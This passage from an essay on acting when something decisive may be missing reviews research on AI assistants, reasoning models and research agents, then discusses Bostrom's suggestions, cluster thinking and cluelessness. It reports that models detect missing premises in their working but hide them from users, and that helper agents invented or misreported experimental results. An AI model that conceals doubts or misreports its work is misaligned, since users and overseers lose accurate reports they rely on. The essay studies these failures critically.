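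Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 general doctors. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those without AI tools, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's advice. The doctors and the model had therefore each included useful things that the other left out.

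### Gaps that a model detects but does not report

Sometimes the gap is in the question. For example, someone might ask what time a train will arrive if it leaves at three o'clock and travels at 80 kilometres an hour, without giving the distance. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that lacked information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer them. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), newer leading models still declined only 19 to 41 per cent of questions that lacked essential information.

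The model has often detected the gap. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models often identified the missing premise early in their working, then continued at length and guessed what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to tell the user. In Parker and Risbey's terms, this is closer to a lack of faithfulness than a lack of completeness, since the final answer omits a doubt that appeared in the working.

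A direct instruction may not fix this. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a test in which models tended to pick one plausible reading of a vague question, even when instructed to ask for more information. If the analyst can see an assistant's working, she should search it for doubts that are missing from the report, but she shouldn't expect to find unknown unknowns there. The question about the grant looks answerable even when a consideration is missing, unlike the question about the train, which can't be answered without the distance.

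### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' false statements to the way developers train and grade them. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so they are partly criticising their own industry. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 2.2 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want developers to penalise wrong answers in the popular tests, and don't think adding separate tests for false statements will be enough.

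People's preferences may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If so, a model is rewarded more for accepting a user's framing than for questioning it.

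The 24 per cent decline that Kirichenko and colleagues found fits this explanation, since reasoning training usually rewards right answers. But such training changes many things at once, so a better test would train the same model twice and penalise wrong answers in only one run. The explanation also can't be complete, because further training in the *Bridging* study made models detect and report more gaps, yet they still reported fewer than they detected.

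Rewards for guessing explain false statements better than they explain omissions. A student who leaves a point out of an essay has not guessed, and loses marks only if the examiner was looking for that point. AI judges like those that Fox and colleagues tested would give an incomplete report almost the same mark as a complete one, so training on those marks would do little to encourage completeness.

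Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by training models using answer keys that a model had written and that tended to leave out correct answers. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with the reference key on a task where that key was complete, and 18.5 points lower on a vocabulary task. The second figure is less reliable because the reference key for the vocabulary task was itself incomplete. Accuracy was lower in all six pairs of training runs on each task.

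### When a second model agrees

The analyst could ask a second model what the first one missed. If the second model finds nothing, that is only slightly reassuring, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

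The same pattern appears in older models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer, though agreement that strong may mean the answer key is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or other features, and when they are more accurate. More accurate models may therefore be worse at finding gaps in each other's analyses.

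Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the assistant's report lacks something decisive, and that a model reviewing it would catch such an omission 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If one reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a decisive omission falls to 15 per cent (0.12 / 0.82). If a second, independent reviewer also finds nothing, it falls to 6 per cent. But if the second reviewer misses nine tenths of what the first one misses, its review adds very little, and the chance falls only to 13 per cent.

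The 87 per cent from the legal test is unsuitable for this calculation. It may overstate how often two open-ended reports share a gap, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers and one of them is often tempting. Wu and colleagues offer some direct evidence that mixing models helps. Teams of models from different companies gave safer advice than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, as long as a strong model did the final review.

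A vote is the wrong way to combine models, since it discards any consideration that only one of them raised. The analyst should put all their lists together and judge each extra item herself, though the combined list is of little use if she can't recognise which items are right. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. This may not reflect knowledge, since 15 people guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time if each question had four options.

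### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

The study closest to AI-assisted alignment research is Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and more money for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

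One question was whether researchers can split a model's personality into traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This matters for safety because such traits can affect whether a model cheats at its task. The other was how to detect, without having the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

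| Paper | Errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | The main measure may be circular, since it counted words typical of a trait after training the model on text typical of that trait | No good reason for choosing those five traits, no comparison with a model trained on general instructions, and no practical use for the method |
| Tables of data | After a few of the model's internal signals failed, the agent concluded that no internal signal could work | No comparison with the main rival methods on real changes in data, and no check against the public code of one rival |

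The agents created some of these gaps by stopping early. The agent studying personality planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to try three methods. It tried one, got some positive results and dropped the other two after five hours.

Both papers disclosed their weaknesses. The reviewer of the paper on tables praised it for "stating (sometimes overstating) every single limitation". During the work, AI reviewers had raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered the most serious, but had listed them among many minor ones. The agents gave all the problems similar weight, and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer of the personality paper called its prose "dense and heavily hedged". Readers can therefore get a candid, specific and nearly complete warning and still not learn which limitation matters.

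The AI reviewers that the agents set up themselves were right never to accept a draft, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected anything. The agents were better at catching errors. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, found the mistake. It could do this by comparing the result with the record of the experiment, but it had no such record to help it notice an experiment that nobody had run.

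Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its overstated negative conclusion. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults, although this agent did use real data. They plan to test newer models.

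### How specific real warnings are

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. In July 2026 it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. OpenAI knew about it, so it was not an unknown unknown. The company may have thought it was outside the card's scope, but anyone who used the card to judge how much AI systems already help build other AI systems would have missed an important fact. A sentence on what the card left out would have helped those readers.

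Researchers' own warnings vary in how informative they are. Wu and colleagues warn of severe harm from AI systems "if their outputs are treated as comprehensive consultation advice". That warning applies to every system they tested, so a doctor choosing between them would learn more from their rates of potential severe harm, which range from 3 per cent for one system to 25 per cent for another.

Kirgis and colleagues admit to biases they can't identify, and say they may have noticed "failures that fit our expectations more readily" when they read the agents' logs. They also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Readers can therefore tell where a mistake is most likely and which way it would push the result, and can check the published logs. Kirgis and colleagues don't estimate how likely such a mistake is to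 change their conclusion.

Fox and colleagues give the most useful warning of the three. Their methods for finding omissions fail when the missing fact is still mentioned elsewhere in the note, as when a finding is left out of the examination but the diagnosis refers to it. A clinic that uses one of these methods therefore knows which omissions its staff must look for themselves.

### What to require of an AI assistant

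Researchers have tested some of the precautions that follow from this evidence, but mostly on medical or factual questions with known answers.

| Requirement | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| List the considerations from the question alone, then check the report for each | Yes, on medical notes. It worked better than asking whether anything was missing, but missed most omissions (Fox and colleagues) |
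| Get lists from models made by different companies, and keep items that only one model raised | Partly. Mixed teams gave safer medical advice (Wu and colleagues), but nobody in these studies pooled lists of policy arguments |
| Have a person write a separate list and add it to the assistant's | Partly. The gain for doctors is a calculation from their separate answers, not something they achieved (Wu and colleagues) |
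| Allow "this can't be answered yet" as a result | Partly. Permission alone is probably too weak, since models often answer even when told to ask for more information |
| State the question as the assistant understood it, with a separate probability that this framing is right | No |
| Rank the limitations, and say which one is most likely to reverse the conclusion | No, though the two rejected papers show why it matters |
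| Report every doubt that appears in the working | No |

The ranking is the easiest of the untested requirements to try. The analyst could ask the assistant for the one limitation most likely to reverse the recommendation, instead of a full list, along with the reason for choosing it and the name of someone outside the foundation who would know. She can check a single limitation in an afternoon. The assistant may choose the wrong one, so she should also ask a person who has not seen its choice to name one.

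She can also test the assistant before she relies on it. The experiment with a secretly removed factor is slow with human analysts, who are scarce and remember earlier cases, but an assistant can write the same report 200 times without seeing its previous attempts. She could give it the complete file on an old grant 100 times, and the file without the decisive interview 100 times. The grant must be one the model could not have read about in training. If the assistant gives a strong warning in 60 of the reports based on the incomplete file and 20 of those based on the complete one, its warnings are informative, at least about gaps like that one. If the numbers are 42 and 40, she should ignore what it writes about whether its reports are complete and spend the time calling people at AI companies.

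## Deciding what to do when something decisive may be missing

The foundation's director may read the analyst's full warning and still find it useless. She could argue that the analysis might have missed a factor in any option, including turning the grant down. If the warning applies equally to everything she could do, it can't change her choice.

A missing factor doesn't affect which option is best if it would change every option by the same amount. Suppose option A is worth 100 and option B is worth 80, and there is a 30 per cent chance of something unforeseen that would take 50 off both. Each loses 15 on average, so A is still ahead by 85 to 65.

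The objection fails when some options are easier to abandon than others. Suppose the unforeseen factor would turn either option's value into an equal loss. Nobody can undo A, but if the factor appeared, the foundation could abandon B half the time without loss.

| Option | Value without the factor (70% chance) | Average value with the factor (30% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 40 |
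| B, if nobody could abandon it | 80 | −80 | 32 |
| B, with an even chance of abandoning it | 80 | −40 | 44 |

A is better if both options are permanent, but B is better if the foundation has an even chance of getting out. The warning reversed the ranking even though it applied to both options.

B is better whenever the chance of a decisive factor is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, B is still better as long as the foundation could abandon it more than a third of the time. But if abandoning B cost more than about 27, A would be better. People also tend to defend projects they have started, so an even chance of being able to abandon B may be optimistic.

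Options can also differ in how much they depend on one long argument. Suppose one plan works only if ten separate claims are all true. If each claim is 97 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are true is 74 per cent. A second plan has two unrelated arguments in its favour, either of which would be enough. If each is 80 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. If the first plan is worth 100 when its reasoning holds and −100 when it doesn't, its expected value is 47. If the second is worth 80 or −80, its expected value is 74.

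How soon a mistake would show also matters. Suppose a parliament could repeal either of two laws equally easily, and each would do 10 units of harm a year if it were a mistake. If the harm from one appears in hospital records after 2 years and the harm from the other only after 15, the first law will have done 20 units of harm by then and the second 150.

Doing nothing isn't always the safer choice, because it can also be hard to reverse. A foundation that turns down a grant application can often fund it the next year, but a family that hesitates over a house may lose it to another buyer.

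### Bostrom's six suggestions

Bostrom ended his 2014 talk with six suggestions for people who suspect they have missed crucial considerations. He admitted he had no crisp answer and offered the suggestions as things to try "a little bit of".

He first advises against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible. The foundation could follow this advice by paying for the grant one year at a time. If the chance of a reversal is 30 per cent, the top of the analyst's range, the grant would lose $0.6 million on average. Suppose a review after the first year would reveal half of the reversals early enough to avoid half of the loss from each. The average loss from a reversal then falls from $9 million to $6.75 million, and the grant roughly breaks even. But if the team publishes its tests in the first year, the review comes too late, because the companies will already know them.

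Keeping options open can also do harm. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Karnofsky calls "option value" a bad concept in policy. He argues that giving a government the power to go either way is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office when it uses that power or what they will want.

Bostrom's second suggestion is to pay for more analysis. Its value depends on how likely it is to find the missing factor. If the analyst puts the chance of a reversal at 20 per cent, the grant has an expected gain of $0.6 million. A study that would catch half of the reversals, with no false alarms, raises this to $1.5 million, so the foundation should be willing to pay up to $0.9 million for it. If the study would catch only one in ten, it is worth less than $0.2 million.

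West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, offers some support for more analysis. He models unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, in which people know the relevant facts but haven't yet worked out what follows from them. Under this model, they can estimate how much they are probably missing and reduce it by thinking longer. This fits Wei Dai's argument about visible problems, which used only ideas the field already had. It doesn't fit the family that has never heard of radon, because they couldn't learn about it just by thinking about their house. More analysis also has no natural stopping point. Someone who has climbed seven steps of a deliberation ladder may climb an eighth and be no more confident about which conclusion the ninth will support.

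His third suggestion is to change expected values by less than a new argument seems to warrant, because yet another argument may follow. Suppose a plan looked worth 100 until a new argument lowered the estimate to −100, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a later argument will restore the original value. The plan is then worth 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20. The same doubt should have applied to the original estimate, making it 20 instead of 100. So the new argument moves the estimate from 20 to −20, a much smaller change than from 100 to −100. But someone has to choose the 40 per cent, and a person who dislikes an argument can always choose a number high enough to ignore it. The walker who finds a loose magnet in his compass should not go on mostly trusting his old heading just because he might discover something else later.

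Bostrom's fourth suggestion is to allow for uncertainty about morality. He imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates bargain, and the person deciding does whatever they agree on. Delegates with 30 per cent of the seats might give way on most questions in return for getting their way on the few that matter most to them. Bostrom thinks this method may not be exactly right but is unlikely to produce totally crazy recommendations. However, it helps mainly with doubts about values. All the delegates rely on the same facts, so a missing fact can mislead them all. The parliament also leaves out any moral theory that nobody has thought of.

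The fifth suggestion is to give more weight to near-term and convenient aims. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic, and whose altruistic reasoning keeps changing direction, might act on the selfish aims until the altruistic reasoning settles. This is reasonable for someone who really has several aims. But it gives a person who cares mainly about the distant future a different aim, without telling them how to pursue the one they have. Near-term actions also have distant effects, as Bostrom's example of the secretary's mailing list shows.

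Finally, Bostrom recommends building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on using power well than on gaining it. Wiser successors might notice what people today have missed. He calls the idea "still quite vague" and admits that a further crucial consideration could show it was a mistake. For instance, institutions that help scientists reason together might also help them build a dangerous technology sooner.

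### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

The second plan in the earlier example was safer because it had two unrelated arguments in its favour. Karnofsky discusses a more general version of this idea in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model of the decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she works out what to do from each of several perspectives and weighs the conclusions. She limits how much any perspective can count according to how likely it is to survive further scrutiny.

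Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then lowers the estimates to allow for doubt. In his example, she halves the vaccination estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity's estimate is still higher if it started more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccination charity's, which it easily could if she counts all the people who might ever live in space.

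A cluster thinker can do the same calculation, but she treats the result as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity. She is fairly confident that the vaccination charity has the stronger organisation, that experts favour it and that similar charities have a better record, so she chooses it.

This protects her from a single bad step in an argument. The economist Robin Hanson once argued for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) from ten propositions that he thought were each 50 to 80 per cent likely. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 9. If one of them actually has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 750,000. A condition that Hanson forgot to list could lower the chance as much.

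Karnofsky also thinks some perspectives contain information about unknown unknowns. Experts may have reasons the analyst has never heard, so their opinion can indicate which conclusion the arguments she hasn't thought of would support. Similarly, he thinks breaking ordinary moral rules often turns out badly for reasons nobody foresaw. This is probably the best argument for consulting past records and rules of thumb as well as a model. But it applies only where experts or earlier generations have relevant experience, and they often have little in AI strategy.

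Readers of the essay pointed out that cluster thinking can miss something decisive. Robert Wiblin imagined a charity that scores 5 out of 5 for the size of its possible benefits but loses overall to another charity. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than previously thought. The first charity's possible benefits are now vastly greater, but its score can't rise above 5, so it still loses. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational when the argument from the size of the universe was so uncertain.

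The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a similar worry about danger. He thought that if someone can imagine a way an action would cause a nuclear meltdown, this one uncertain but very important perspective should be able to outweigh several trivial ones. Most omission warnings are about possibilities of this kind, so a cluster thinker who strictly limits how much uncertain perspectives count may underweight a good warning.

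Rationalising is also easier with many perspectives than with one model. Helen Toner noted that someone who loses one argument can produce another, and Beckstead admitted that he worried about doing this. If he had ten arguments and a critic refuted one, he could say he still had nine. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes rationalisation for good judgement, and good judgement for rationalisation.

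He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice. This works well with a warning that something may be missing, because readers can see from a written chain of reasoning where a factor might be missing, and a decision based on several perspectives depends less on whether readers find it.

### Whether unawareness leaves any reason to choose

All this advice assumes that some options are better protected than others against what we haven't thought of. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) denies this for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He argues that nobody can compare the total value of any strategies for that aim.

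DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for its consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that its total consequences are better. It isn't enough that the action seems like a good idea.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason. She can't say that the total is higher, lower or equal.
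3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse, because people foresee many outcomes only in outline and others not at all.

So nobody is justified in preferring one action to another based on their total consequences. DiGiovanni also applies this to saving resources and leaving decisions to wiser successors, so it covers Bostrom's advice.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose reasonable estimates of a plan's value run from −60 to 60, and there is no good reason to favour any number in between. Adding a small bonus of 1 to the plan shifts the range to between −59 and 61, which still doesn't show whether the plan is better than doing nothing. The two options therefore weren't exactly tied, because the bonus would have broken a tie.

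An earlier paper, Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), reached a similar result using the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative is better according to every reasonable set of probabilities. With a range of −60 to 60, the rule permits either carrying out the plan or doing nothing. Mogensen finds that many of effective altruists' rankings of what to work on are hard to reconcile with this rule, given the importance of indirect effects.

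DiGiovanni accepts that people can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, and that they can trust their judgement about smaller-scale effects when they understand how those effects come about and have often succeeded in similar cases. The argument therefore does not affect a family buying a house to live in. It barely affects the foundation's director if she cares only about the next few years, but it affects her a great deal if she wants the tests to improve the whole future of humanity.

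The third premise seems the weakest. One of DiGiovanni's reasons for it is that altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. This is good evidence that more reversals will come, but it doesn't show that every comparison is hopeless. His other reason, that nobody has experience of superintelligence or of a civilisation spread across space, is stronger.

DiGiovanni's conclusion is also extremely broad. In August 2026 he told a reader that people are probably clueless at present about how any two actions compare from an impartial point of view, which would include starting a nuclear war and preventing one. Some philosophers reply that certain actions are so obviously better than others that one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can see total consequences directly, so an intuition about them is only as good as the person's understanding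 of what would happen. Readers who are more confident that nuclear war is bad overall than that all three premises are true can reasonably reject the argument, but they still have to work out where it goes wrong.

### What the replies have to assume

Many people who work on AI safety reply more simply that any one piece of work could do harm, but the work as a whole is good in expectation. Suppose 100 projects each have a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. On average, each does 2 units of net good, so together they do 200. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that they do harm overall is less than 2 per cent.

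This reply depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the 60 per cent figure is justified. Karnofsky thought odds of 51 to 49 too favourable for people trying to influence the distant future. At those odds, the 100 projects would still have a total expected value of 20, but would have about a 38 per cent chance of doing harm overall. If nobody can say whether the right figure is 40 or 60 per cent, the total expected value could be negative, and the reply depends on an assumption that DiGiovanni disputes.

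The second is that the projects don't all go wrong for the same reason. Only the claim of safety in numbers depends on this. If successful safety work leads companies to deploy AI too early, as Dai fears, this could turn all 100 projects from good to bad. If the 60 per cent figure is right, the total would still be 200 on average, but there would be a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

One defence of the 60 per cent is that good forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions. DiGiovanni quotes a critic, Lewis, who argues that the same kind of thinking should produce guesses about long-run effects that are at least better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses against results, and that intuitions may instead reflect, for example, which possibilities people find interesting. The forecasting record is some evidence, but it comes from questions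 that resolve within a few years, so it supports guesses about the near future much better than guesses about the next million years.

A different reply is that unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on how ordinary actions change which people are born over thousands of years. MacAskill accepts that any action has a large chance of doing harm in this way, but he thinks an equal chance of doing more good than expected cancels this out, which leaves the effects people can estimate.

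The reply works well for his example. If someone drives to the shop instead of walking, she may delay a stranger and so change which child the stranger later has. She has no reason to think driving is more likely than walking to lead to the birth of a tyrant. The reply works less well when there are specific reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. A pause in AI development might give researchers more time or cause a dangerous jump when it ends, and not knowing which effect is larger is no reason to call them equal. DiGiovanni adds that discovering a new consideration changes what people should expect of the ones still undiscovered, so any balance between them would not last.

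A reader named Robi Rahman answered that this would be great news, because we can correct our estimates if discoveries show which way they are biased. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, with no clear way to combine them.

However, the reply only has to assume that the unknown effects cancel roughly, leaving a remainder smaller than the known effect. If a plan has known benefits worth 3 and its unknown effects add or subtract at most 1 on average, it is worth between 2 and 4, and the decision is easy. If the unknown effects could add or subtract 50, the known benefits are almost irrelevant. The assumption is often plausible for someone who cares about the next decade, but someone who cares about billions of years of future lives needs a strong argument for it.

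*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the assumption altogether. In one version of its method, a person sets aside everyone for whom she can't tell which option is better, then chooses the best option for the rest. For example, she might know that malaria nets help children now but have no idea whether they help or harm people born in a thousand years. She would then buy the nets for the children's sake. The method favours near-term aims, so it provides a principled basis for Bostrom's fifth suggestion.

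It has odd results too. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, though they argue that a natural way of extending it to a series of choices prevents people from losing out as a result. DiGiovanni also doubts that there is a non-arbitrary way to decide which effects to group together as the ones a person can weigh.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 essay, discusses a more practical response, which is to act as if the sceptical argument were wrong. If the argument is right, no choice is better than another, so people lose nothing by ignoring it. This reasoning assumes that total consequences are the only reason to do anything. Someone who also values honesty does lose something by ignoring the argument if her plan for the distant future requires her to mislead the public.

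The debate is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in August 2026, and that the judges did not award an extra prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. Their decision is only weak evidence for the argument, because all three judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen, had published on the problem.

An author who recommends a project for its long-run effects can at least tell readers which assumption she relies on. If the foundation's director wants to improve the distant future, the analyst could write:

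> Our estimate covers the next five years. We recommend the grant for its later effects only if you accept that those we have not thought of are about as likely to help as to harm. We have no evidence for this assumption, and companies' responses to the tests could make it false.
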